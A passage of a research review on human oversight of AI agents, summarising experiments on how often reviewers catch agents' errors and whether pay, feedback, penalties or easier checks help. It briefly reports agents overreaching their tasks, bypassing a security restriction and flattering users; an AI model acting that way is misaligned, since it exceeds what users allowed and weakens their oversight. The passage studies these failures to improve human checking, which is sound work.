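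Asking for approval only at consequential steps is another way to save effort. Yan's second group received 10 requests instead of 18. Those 10 included all seven cases of overreach, yet the group blocked slightly less overreach than the group that decided everything. The sessions lasted about eleven minutes, which may be too short for fewer requests to make a difference, since weeks of constant requests would tire people much more. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people almost always examined an action, such as placing an order, when Operator prompted them to confirm it. But three quarters of them still went along with the unnecessary registration, perhaps because a request shows people when to look without showing them what is wrong.

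Visible failures helped participants find defects the most. Dissanayake and colleagues also included tasks in which the agent's code failed the tests and a comment pointed to the problem, and participants readily identified these defects. Seeing a visible failure may also have made them more careful briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

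Participants also improved during the session, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. Participants were no more likely to check in the second half, but when they did check, they more often recognised the defect. Practice and suspicion probably both helped. After seeing the results, one participant thought there might be "a trap in the questions". Someone using an agent at work seldom gets such prompt feedback and has no reason to expect traps.

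### What users and developers report

Interviews and surveys can show how people decide they have checked enough, but not what share of errors they detect, because people cannot report errors they never noticed.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said people could ignore the code if they could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement. That guarantee is hard to give, as the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the tests. A participant in that experiment also relied on passing tests: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

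The developers also took other shortcuts. Several read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. This is risky because a good plan can still end in a wrong action, as in the example from He and colleagues' study where an agent planned a trip to Japan well but made a wrong booking. The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and some skimmed its output for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when it used a programming language or library they did not know, although this is where they were least able to spot a mistake.

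Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let the agent run freely on prototypes but carefully checked its changes to existing products. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were fairly experienced with agents, so the interviews cannot show how common each habit is among developers in general.

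Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, who described how checking lapses over repeated use. One examined the AI's work at first, then stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Some people deliberately skipped checks when a task was unimportant. Others realized they had stopped paying attention only after a visible failure, such as finding that a cited article didn't exist. Both users and interviewers could easily have missed lapses that caused no visible failure.

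Surveys of agent failures also miss the ones that users don't notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 ways in which agents depart from what their users expect. They asked 73 experienced users to rate some of these failures. Users tended to expect the types they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing a security restriction was rated among the most serious, and only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had ever experienced it, as far as they knew.

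These ratings are partly guesswork, because some people were imagining the failures they rated. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people may mostly know about the failures that are easy to notice. Memory is unreliable too. Thirteen of the 16 people who read a description of an agent being excessively positive towards its user said that this had happened to them, but nobody had mentioned it when Mittal and colleagues first asked for an example of a failure.

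### How the researchers paid participants

Neither these seven studies nor He and colleagues randomly assigned people to different levels or kinds of pay, so they cannot show whether money changes how many of an agent's errors people catch. Only Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, mention paying for correct judgements, and they offered everyone the same bonus.

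| Study | Payment | Extra pay for correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Not stated | None stated |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Paid, amount not stated | None stated |
| Yan | $10 for about 11 minutes | None stated |
| Tang and colleagues | $25 an hour | None stated |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | $40 gift card for a one-hour interview | Not applicable |
| Mittal and colleagues | $25 for a survey, typically 42 minutes | Not applicable |
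| Chen and colleagues | Amount not stated | Accuracy bonus for all |

Participants in Yan's study received $10, or more than $50 an hour, and still approved at least 40% of the overreach they saw. As far as the paper reports, they earned the same whatever they decided, so the fee gave them no particular reason to decide well. Stakes can also influence effort without any payment. One programmer in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues said they made less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". A separate experiment, in which managers reviewed work credited to an "AI employee", examined responsibility instead of pay.

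In the study with the accuracy bonus, 30 Prolific participants judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Each participant judged one correct and one incorrect plan by a language model, and 76% of these judgements were right. Participants also rejected 12% of the plans by a conventional planning program, all of which were correct. If they rejected the language model's correct plans equally often, they caught about 64% of its incorrect ones, which is towards the upper end of the detection rates in this section. However, the puzzles were small and self-contained, and there was no comparison group without the bonus.

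With another set of plans, the researchers told participants whether each plan was right, and why, before asking them to accept or reject it. Accuracy was 88%. The improvement is not evidence of better detection, because participants already had the answer, although Chen and colleagues credit the explanations. More oddly, 12% of the judgements were still wrong when people had the answer and a financial reason to use it. Some may have misunderstood what "accept" meant, and others may not have been paying attention.

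## Why would a careful person accept a wrong step?

Checking takes time and effort whether or not there is an error to find. A reviewer who weighs that effort against the likely gain will sometimes accept an AI's work while knowing it may well be wrong. Better pay should reduce misses if most of them happen this way, but it should do much less if reviewers miss errors because they cannot recognise them.

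### When accepting pays better

The simplest version of this idea gives the person two options: accept the AI's answer, or ignore it and work out their own. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) used this version to train AI systems that suit the people who rely on them, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) used it to explain overreliance.

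Let a be the AI's chance of being right about an item, and h the person's chance of being right when working alone. A correct result earns a reward g, a wrong one costs a penalty b, and working alone has a cost c in time and effort. On average, accepting is worth

a·g − (1 − a)·b = a(g + b) − b

and working alone is worth

h·g − (1 − h)·b − c = h(g + b) − b − c.

Accepting is the better choice when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Adding b to both sides and dividing by g + b gives the acceptance rule:

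a ≥ h − c/(g + b)

If working out an answer took no effort, people would accept the AI's answer only when it was at least as likely to be right as their own. Any effort lowers that threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 6p, the amount Holstein and colleagues paid in the standard condition of their experiment. Suppose also that a wrong answer carries no penalty and that a person would give up 1p to avoid working out the answer alone. The threshold then falls by 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 85% of the time should accept an AI that is right 70% of the time.

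Over 100 items, accepting everything earns this person 420p. Working alone earns 510p but takes effort worth 100p, which leaves 410p. Accepting therefore leaves the person 10p better off, but whoever needs the results gets 30 wrong ones instead of 15. A reward of 7p would be just enough to make working alone the better choice. A 6p reward with a 1p penalty would also be enough, because the rule depends only on the sum of the two.

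Holstein and colleagues stress that overreliance can arise in this way "even under perfect information". The person in the example knows exactly how good the AI is and makes no mistake in reasoning. Overreliance arises because the reviewer makes the effort while someone else bears most of the loss. If each wrong result costs an employer £10, the same penny's worth of effort should lower the threshold by only about 0.001.

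The rule depends on Bansal and colleagues' strong assumptions that people choose rationally, that they are equally accurate on every item, and that the AI's stated confidence matches its real chance of being right. The cost c is also hard to estimate. Holstein and colleagues estimated that a person working alone took 20 seconds to reach an answer. At £8.10 an hour, the rate that He and colleagues paid, that time is worth 4.5p, which would lower the threshold by 0.75 if the reward were 6p. The person who is right 85% of the time should then accept an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Hardly anyone would do that, so people evidently don't value every second of their effort at their hourly wage. The rule is more useful for showing the direction in which pay should change people's behaviour than for predicting how many errors they will miss.

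### Checking instead of starting again

Someone reviewing an agent's flight booking rarely books the flight from scratch. They compare the booking with the request and step in if something looks wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this kind of work. Their worker can hand a task to the AI, choose how much effort to spend on checking the result, and redo the task after finding an error. Checking is worthwhile when

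(chance that the AI is wrong) × (chance that the check finds the error) × (gain from correcting it) > cost of the check.

Suppose that a check finds half the errors of the AI that is right 70% of the time, and that each correction earns 6p. The check is then worth an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 6p = 0.9p. At £8.10 an hour, a person earns that in four seconds, so a longer check is worth less than the time it takes.

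The middle term depends on both effort and ability. One formula Huang and colleagues use for it is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is effort, from 0 to 1, and α is how good the worker is at finding errors. At full effort, a worker with an α of 3 finds 95% of the errors, and one with an α of 0.1 finds about 10%. A bonus may persuade both to try harder, but the second will find very few extra errors.

Errors missed through low effort therefore need a different remedy from errors missed through lack of ability. In the flight example, anyone willing to open the search results could have caught the 12:40 departure. But a traveller who doesn't know an obscure fare rule could reread the booking repeatedly without noticing that the ticket is invalid.

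Low effort and low ability are hard to tell apart by watching people, because those who expect to find nothing have little reason to look. In the model, a small difference in ability can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all. A reviewer who approves an action after two seconds may seem lazy but actually be unable to spot an error even with more time, in which case paying them to look longer would waste money.

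### What five pence can buy

In the experiment by He and colleagues, a correct result earned a £0.05 bonus, or about 22 seconds' pay. For someone who cares only about the money, checking a result is worth that much only if it turns certain failure into certain success. If checking raises the chance of a correct result from 50% to 80%, it is worth £0.015, or less than seven seconds' pay.

Participants could earn more from some repairs. Someone who split the faulty step in the currency plan could collect one bonus for the plan and another for the result, together equal to 44 seconds' pay. But checking an agent can take much longer. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reviewers of web research needed about four minutes to catch an error, and four minutes' work at the same hourly rate would pay more than 50p.

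This calculation treats every second as money lost, which is only partly true for crowdworkers. Their fee for the session is fixed, so finishing early raises their hourly earnings only if another study is waiting. They also have reasons other than the bonus to work carefully. The study by He and colleagues admitted only people with an approval rate above 90% on earlier work, so its participants had a record to protect. Many people also simply want to do a task properly. The 22 seconds are a limit on what the bonus could add to these motives, and a bonus that small would probably add little.

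### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). In five studies with 731 people, they varied how hard the task was, how easy the AI's answer was to check, and how much a correct answer paid.

Participants had to find which of four possible exits a maze's starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

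The first study used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. When participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the small ones, as expected if tracing a longer path takes more effort. Other participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so they could check the answer by following the line. The highlighting reduced overreliance for the largest mazes and made no difference for the smallest, where checking was already easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a benefit for the medium mazes, but did not find a clear one.

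They then made the route harder to check by writing it as a list of moves ("left, up, right..."). Participants relied on wrong suggestions more with this list than with the highlighting, and about as much as with no route at all. Another version made errors more obvious by turning the part of the route beyond the wall blue, and participants accepted none of its wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw this version, but none of them could earn a bonus, so people may not need extra pay to catch an error that is easy enough to see.

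In the fourth study, 114 participants each solved large mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. At the base rate of $12 an hour, the low bonus equaled three seconds of pay and the high bonus two and a half minutes. The AI was wrong about one time in five, so checking its answer was worth at most about half a second of pay under the low bonus and 30 seconds under the high one, even if the check always found and corrected the error.

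Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was $0.50 than when it was $0.01. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. These numbers appear to be log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high with the $0.01 bonus, and a person who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at $0.50 would accept about 72% at $0.01.

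The highlighted route had a larger effect in the same study (estimate 2.47). Making the check easier therefore did more than raising the bonus fiftyfold, though this comparison holds only for these mazes and these two bonuses.

In the last study, 76 people could either earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or accept fewer credits to see its route as well. The price changed after each choice until the person had roughly no preference between the two options. People gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for a written one, which shows that they would pay to avoid some of the effort, even though the amount was just under two cents.

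The pay result rests on only about four wrong suggestions per person. Everyone also experienced both bonuses, so the contrast may have made $0.01 feel insultingly small. The measure leaves out false alarms, so people may only have become more willing to reject suggestions. That seems unlikely, because the AI was usually right and blind rejection would have cost them money. The more serious limitation is that the task required little more than effort. Anyone who traces a maze for long enough will find the exit, so money had a good chance of working.

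### When effort is not what is missing

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied a task where more effort does not guarantee an answer. Two hundred people read short biographies and decided whether each subject was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion.

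Zhang and colleagues treated a biography as hard when several answers seemed plausible, measured by how much people disagreed when they classified it without the AI. Participants accepted far more wrong suggestions on the hard biographies than on the easy ones. The highlights reduced overreliance on the easy biographies but not on the hard ones. In the maze studies, highlighting had helped only when the task was hard. The results are compatible because a highlighted route shows whether the AI went through a wall, whereas a highlighted word in a biography shows only what influenced the AI. Readers who don't already know whether the person is a physician or a surgeon still have nothing to check the suggestion against.

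Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because wrong suggestions also misled people on the easiest biographies, which they could usually classify correctly on their own. The experiment could not show the effect of money, because every correct answer earned £0.01, equal to between four and five seconds' pay.

Another explanation is that competent-looking work makes people overestimate the AI. He and colleagues suspected that their neatly numbered plans had this effect. Such a reviewer overestimates a in the acceptance rule. As pay rises, the threshold rises towards the person's own accuracy but never exceeds it. Someone who is right 85% of the time and believes that the AI is right 95% of the time will therefore accept its answer however large the bonus. If checking is possible without redoing the work, a very large bonus might still justify checking, since the reviewer allows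 for a 5% chance of error.

Data from He and colleagues slightly support this explanation. Participants generally inclined to trust automation judged the agent's execution a little less accurately (a correlation of −0.17), as did those with more experience of automatic assistants (−0.20). The maze studies have little bearing on it because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately played down trust. They gave the AI no name, told participants they could reject its suggestions, and did not reveal how accurate it was.

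Careful reviewers may also start from the agent's answer and look for evidence that fits it. Mostly correct work contains plenty of such evidence, so the harder these reviewers work, the more support they find for the answer. This may be why some people in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked an agent's arithmetic but missed an error elsewhere.

Psychologists have long debated whether money can correct such habits of thought. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi for four well-known biases and raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. One of the biases was anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. With the highest stakes, students took 40% longer to respond, but their performance improved very little or not at all. The study did not involve an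 AI, so the parallel with reviewing an AI's work is loose, though an AI's answer could well act as an anchor.

### What should happen when pay rises

These explanations lead to different expectations for an accuracy bonus.

| Why the reviewer misses the error | Time spent checking | Errors caught | What should help more than pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs more than it is worth | Rises | More, without more false alarms | Making the check quicker |
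| The reviewer lacks the knowledge | May rise | About the same, unless false alarms also rise | Training, or the missing information |
| The work looks competent | Hardly changes | About the same | Evidence of how often the AI is wrong |
| The reviewer looks for confirmation | Rises | About the same, perhaps with more confidence | A prompt to look for what could be wrong |

Low effort is the only explanation that predicts a clear improvement from paying people to find errors. People already make the easiest checks without a bonus, and the most laborious ones may not be worth the effort even with one, so the improvement should come from errors that take moderate effort to find.

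The evidence so far does not favour a single explanation. The maze result fits low effort. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and, when advice was available, gave more correct answers, which also suggests that effort matters. But they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people were without AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an accuracy bonus barely changed the overall accuracy of unassisted raters (67.3% without it, 68.9% with it).

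The same bonus could therefore affect detection of an agent's errors differently depending on the error. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a larger bonus might well have led more people to compare the Japan itinerary with the request. In the currency task, it would have helped people who had forgotten how the agent read its plans only if it led them to reread the instructions.

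## Does a bonus for accuracy help people catch more AI errors?

A bonus sometimes helps, but its size does not explain when. Three experiments offered extra pay for accuracy to only some participants. The largest bonus, worth an hour's pay, did not clearly improve overall accuracy, and an experiment with nearly 2,800 participants found no gain from a smaller one. In the third experiment, people who could earn 20 cents per correct answer rejected an AI's wrong answers about twice as often as people who could not. However, those offered the bonus also learned after every question whether their answer was right, so the bonus may explain only part of the difference.

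### Emissions figures, facts and puzzles

Beck and colleagues asked people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure attributed to "the AI", for example that the company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions other than those from purchased electricity, such as business travel.) Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the figures and planted the kinds of error that language models had made with similar tables.

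The study split its 2,784 participants at random in three separate ways. Half could win £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Half had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the others. Only the remaining seven tables counted towards the results.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Prolific participants to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Participants could search the web before judging each sentence, and a panel of trained fact-checkers provided the right answers. Anyone who judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right earned a bonus equal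 to an hour's pay. The researchers also built a second AI to check facts, and the results on pay concern the 280 sentences on which it was least confident.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

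In the first study, without any bonus, people solved 46% of the puzzles on their own. With the chatbot available, they solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it accepted about 80% of its wrong answers. The third study tested whether money and feedback would help people do better. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they found out immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 got neither the money nor the feedback.

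### What changed when people could earn more

| Experiment | Bonus | Measure | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | Figures judged correctly | About 67% | No meaningful difference |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | An hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy | Hard sentences judged correctly, without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Shaw and Nave | $0.20 and a lottery entry per correct answer, plus feedback | Wrong AI answers rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |

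The prize that Beck and colleagues offered had no meaningful effect on accuracy, misses or false alarms. People who could win it rejected very slightly more figures, including some correct ones. The sample was large enough that a gain in accuracy of more than two or three points would probably have shown up, because a difference of about two points was statistically significant when the same sample was split in half a different way.

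The Google DeepMind result is much less precise because a typical group had only about 70 people. The small rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the published margin of error ranges from a fall of about three points to a gain of about eight.

However, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the fact-checking AI had judged wrongly. These sentences were also harder for people, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus helped with harder material. These participants never saw the AI's verdicts, so they were not resisting bad advice. The conclusion may be right, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons. The published averages also imply that accuracy on the other sentences fell from 71% to about 70%.

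These percentages also do not show how many of Gemini's errors people caught. Accuracy counts both the false sentences that participants rejected and the true ones they accepted, and the results for the bonus do not separate the two.

The improvement is clearer in Shaw and Nave's experiment. When participants had consulted the chatbot, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (7.8%, compared with 12.4%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not merely more suspicious. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the criterion (c) fell only from 1.0 to 0.8. When they rejected a wrong answer, they usually went on to solve the puzzle, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

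### When a second AI helps with the checking

Some participants at Google DeepMind could see the fact-checking AI's work. The AI splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. Its confidence score comes from running it 50 times and counting how many of the usable runs agree.

Jain and colleagues showed different parts of this output to different groups. One group saw only the search results, and another also saw the selected evidence. Other groups saw various combinations of the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. A "debate" group read two write-ups of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. Help that included a verdict was more leading, because it pointed towards an answer.

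The bonus experiment used one form of each kind. The table compares them with no help at all, on the 280 hard sentences.

| What participants saw | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus | Checker right, no bonus | Checker wrong, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 67.3% | 68.9% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower | 86% | About 45% |

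(The 45% is an estimate from the other averages.)

Evidence alone helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right, but when they were wrong, people did much worse than those who had no help, which Jain and colleagues count as overreliance.

There is no sign that the bonus helped people resist a wrong verdict from the AI. Among people who could earn the bonus, those who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict had about one-third the odds of correctly judging a sentence the AI had got wrong, compared with unassisted people. Without the bonus, they had a little under half the odds. The gap probably grew because the bonus helped the unassisted group.

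Both assisted bonus groups worked a week after the unassisted bonus group and the groups without a bonus, which complicates this comparison. People in this pool tended to improve with practice, which should have favoured the later groups, so the delay probably did not hide a benefit from the bonus. But each group had different people, and chance differences between the groups could have hidden a small benefit.

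The bonus also slowed people down by about the same amount, whatever help they had. They seem to have tried harder but didn't get more sentences right overall. People who have just read a coherent argument with quotations may spend the extra time confirming it.

### How much of the improvement came from feedback?

Feedback could have helped participants in the puzzle experiment in two ways. It showed them that the chatbot was often wrong, which people who trust a fluent explanation might not otherwise discover. It also showed them that the obvious answer to this type of puzzle is usually wrong, which is useful to know with or without a chatbot.

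The results suggest that the second lesson mattered a good deal. Each participant solved one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point in the session. On that puzzle, accuracy was 42.4% in the group without pay and feedback and 64.2% in the group with both. This 22-point difference is larger than the improvement on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, from 30.7% to 45.5%. Accuracy also rose where the chatbot was right, from 68.5% to 81.0%. Pay and feedback therefore made people better at the puzzles in general, which must explain some of the extra rejections. The chatbot's influence hardly weakened, since people with pay and feedback were still 36 points more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 38 points for the others.

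Shaw and Nave attribute the effect to the combination of pay and feedback, and their design can't show how much each contributed. A group with pay but no feedback would have separated the two. Comparing the groups' answers to the first question, before anyone had received feedback, might also separate them, but the main results average over all the questions.

Other experiments suggest that either feedback or a bonus can work alone. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions performed, and the study mentions no bonus. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* describes no feedback and also reports more correct answers when money was at stake, but participants could lose money as well as earn it.

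Showing people errors appears to be a poor substitute for telling them about the errors. In the emissions task, seeing three wrong figures at the start had no effect on how people judged the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people already held firm views about AI, or that they judged each table on its own. A simpler possible explanation is that nobody told them the figures were wrong, so those who missed the errors would have thought the AI had started well.

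This limits what we can learn about agents from the puzzle experiment. A traveller who approves the wrong flight will eventually find out, though perhaps weeks later, and one who approves an agent's slightly overpriced hotel may never find out.

### A prize that few people could win

Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to only the top 10% of participants, so the prize was worth an average of 7.5p per person, or 0.75p for each of the ten tables. Participants typically spent most of a minute on a table, but 0.75p is about three seconds' pay at £8.10 an hour, the rate that He and colleagues paid. The seven scored tables probably included two that most people got wrong, so winning would usually have required getting at least one of them right. Someone who doubted their understanding of emissions accounting had little reason to try for the prize. Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have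 been too small or seemed out of reach.

The hour's pay at Google DeepMind was far more generous, but the 80% threshold put it out of reach for many. Suppose that someone judges 67% of sentences correctly and that each judgement is independent. Over 14 sentences, about the number people judged in an hour, this person has an 11% chance of reaching 80%. Over only six sentences, the minimum, the chance is 36%. The rule therefore gave an average participant a reason to stop early. (The real chances were probably a little better, because participants also judged some easier sentences.)

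By the same calculation, raising accuracy from 67% to 73% over 14 sentences would increase the chance of a bonus from 11% to 23%. That increase is worth about seven minutes' pay, or half a minute's pay per sentence. Judging a sentence took around four minutes, so even a bonus that doubled the hourly rate could justify only slightly longer checks.

In the puzzle experiment, people earned the bonus one answer at a time and did not have to beat anyone. At $12 an hour, the rate in the maze experiment, $0.20 is a minute's pay. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, a check that always found and corrected the error was also worth about half a minute. (The lottery added little. If there was a single $20 prize, each entry was worth about two cents.)

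Careful work earned roughly the same in the puzzle and fact-checking experiments, so the amount of money cannot explain why their results differ. A better explanation is how much the extra effort could achieve, because half a minute's thought can be enough to see through a puzzle but is not much time to research a factual claim. The way people earned the money may also have mattered. Holstein and colleagues offered a bonus that people could earn on every item, and reliance on the AI fell from 51% to 13%, although people then also ignored the AI where it was better than they were.

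### Errors that more effort might not find

The emissions experiment shows how strongly detection depends on the type of error:

- Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip.
- They caught about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong cell of the table, such as last year's emissions.
- They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

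A reviewer can find a wrong digit by looking carefully at the table, but finding a broken rule requires understanding the rule, for example that a figure must cover the whole company and not just some of its sites. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but only someone who knew two different ways of accounting for purchased electricity could tell. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure, and the rest raised a false alarm.

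Beck and colleagues think the difficulty of the task, more than a lack of motivation, may have limited performance. Some participants wrote that they found the work interesting in itself, and many spent longer on it than expected. Accuracy also varied greatly between tables, which would not happen if people were clicking through without reading.

That explanation fits the broken rules better than the wrong digits. Participants missed almost one wrong digit in five, and more care should have caught some of those. The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, so catching even the hardest errors did not depend entirely on knowledge that people lacked. The reported detection rates for each type of error combine people with and without the bonus, so a small gain on the easy errors could have gone unnoticed.

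Many people could solve the puzzles, however, once they stopped to think. Extra effort should help most with tasks like this, which resemble the maze task more than the emissions task. An agent's mistake in booking the 12:40 flight for someone who wanted a morning departure is like the puzzles, while the ticket that breaks an obscure fare rule is closer to the emissions figures that participants caught 31% of the time.

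### When rejecting a figure takes more work

Requiring people to type in the right figure did affect their behaviour, but Beck and colleagues describe the effect in three different ways. According to the abstract, the requirement reduced engagement and made people accept more wrong figures. In the descriptive results, people did reject fewer figures and miss more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms and were slightly more accurate (68%, compared with 66%). In the regression, which adjusts for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, people again rejected fewer figures and raised fewer false alarms, but their accuracy did not change.

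These accounts are compatible, but the abstract of the version that Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 still reports the additional misses without the reduction in false alarms. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that the requirement made people worse at the task, which the results do not support.

Saving effort explains why people rejected fewer figures, but not why accuracy didn't fall. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so rejecting fewer figures would normally lower accuracy. Perhaps the requirement also kept people from rejecting correct figures. Someone who suspects a figure, looks for the right one and arrives at the same number will realise that the AI was correct.

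The same trade-off could arise with agents, because specifying a different action by hand takes much more work than approving the proposed one. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, even a small increase in misses makes the trade-off a poor one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's figures and another correct the rejected ones.

### Who caught more errors

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI and automation missed fewer errors and judged more figures correctly, but they also raised more false alarms. Their advantage may have come partly from the high share of wrong figures, and the same scepticism could lower accuracy with a more reliable AI.

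Time spent on the task is harder to interpret. Its simple correlation with accuracy was close to zero, but in the regression, which divided people into four groups by time, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors. They also raised more false alarms.

In the puzzle experiments, Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves. The researchers did not assign these traits at random, so the results do not show that making people more sceptical would help them catch more errors. In the second study, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%, but there was no reliable sign that it made people worse at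 telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

Practice may have improved accuracy more than the bonus did. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people for a later round without a bonus, unassisted accuracy on the hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Many participants had done similar work in the meantime, although some of the rise could reflect who chose to come back.

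The best form of help also changed. In the earlier rounds, the fact-checking AI alone judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly. Leaving the 280 sentences it was least certain about to a majority vote of unassisted people raised this to 89.3%, and giving those people the search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%. In the later round, the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. People who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence score, did worse on the hard sentences than people who worked alone (70.0% vs. 74.1%).

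## Do penalties and personal responsibility make people check more?

The bonuses in the previous section did not depend on the kind of mistake a reviewer made. A penalty can apply to just one kind, such as approving the wrong flight, which changes how suspicious a reviewer should be. A fine for missed errors should therefore make people catch more of them, even if they don't look more carefully.

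### How suspicious should a reviewer be?

Suppose a reviewer thinks an action has a chance p of being wrong. Flagging it earns the value of a detection if it is wrong, but incurs the cost of a false alarm if it is right. Accepting it incurs the cost of a miss if it is wrong, but earns the value of a correct acceptance if it is right. On average, flagging is the better choice when

p × (value of a detection + cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm).

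The chance p depends on how common errors are and on how bad this particular action looks. Signal detection theory expresses how bad it looks as a likelihood ratio. If a certain appearance is four times as common among wrong actions as among correct ones, its likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying this by the odds that any action is wrong gives the odds that this one is. The reviewer should therefore flag an action when its likelihood ratio exceeds

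β = (share of correct items ÷ share of wrong items) × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a detection + cost of a miss).

If 5% of the actions are wrong, the first factor is 95 ÷ 5 = 19. With all four payoffs equal to 1, the payoffs cancel out, so β is also 19. If the penalty for a miss rises to 10, the payoffs contribute 2 ÷ 11 and β falls to about 3.5. The reviewer should then flag any action with more than a 15% chance of being wrong, instead of more than 50%.

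The table shows how this affects a reviewer who judges 1,000 actions, 50 of which are wrong. The reviewer has a d′ of 1.7, about the same as the two equally sensitive reviewers in the first section's example.

| Payoffs | β | Flag if the chance of an error is above | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
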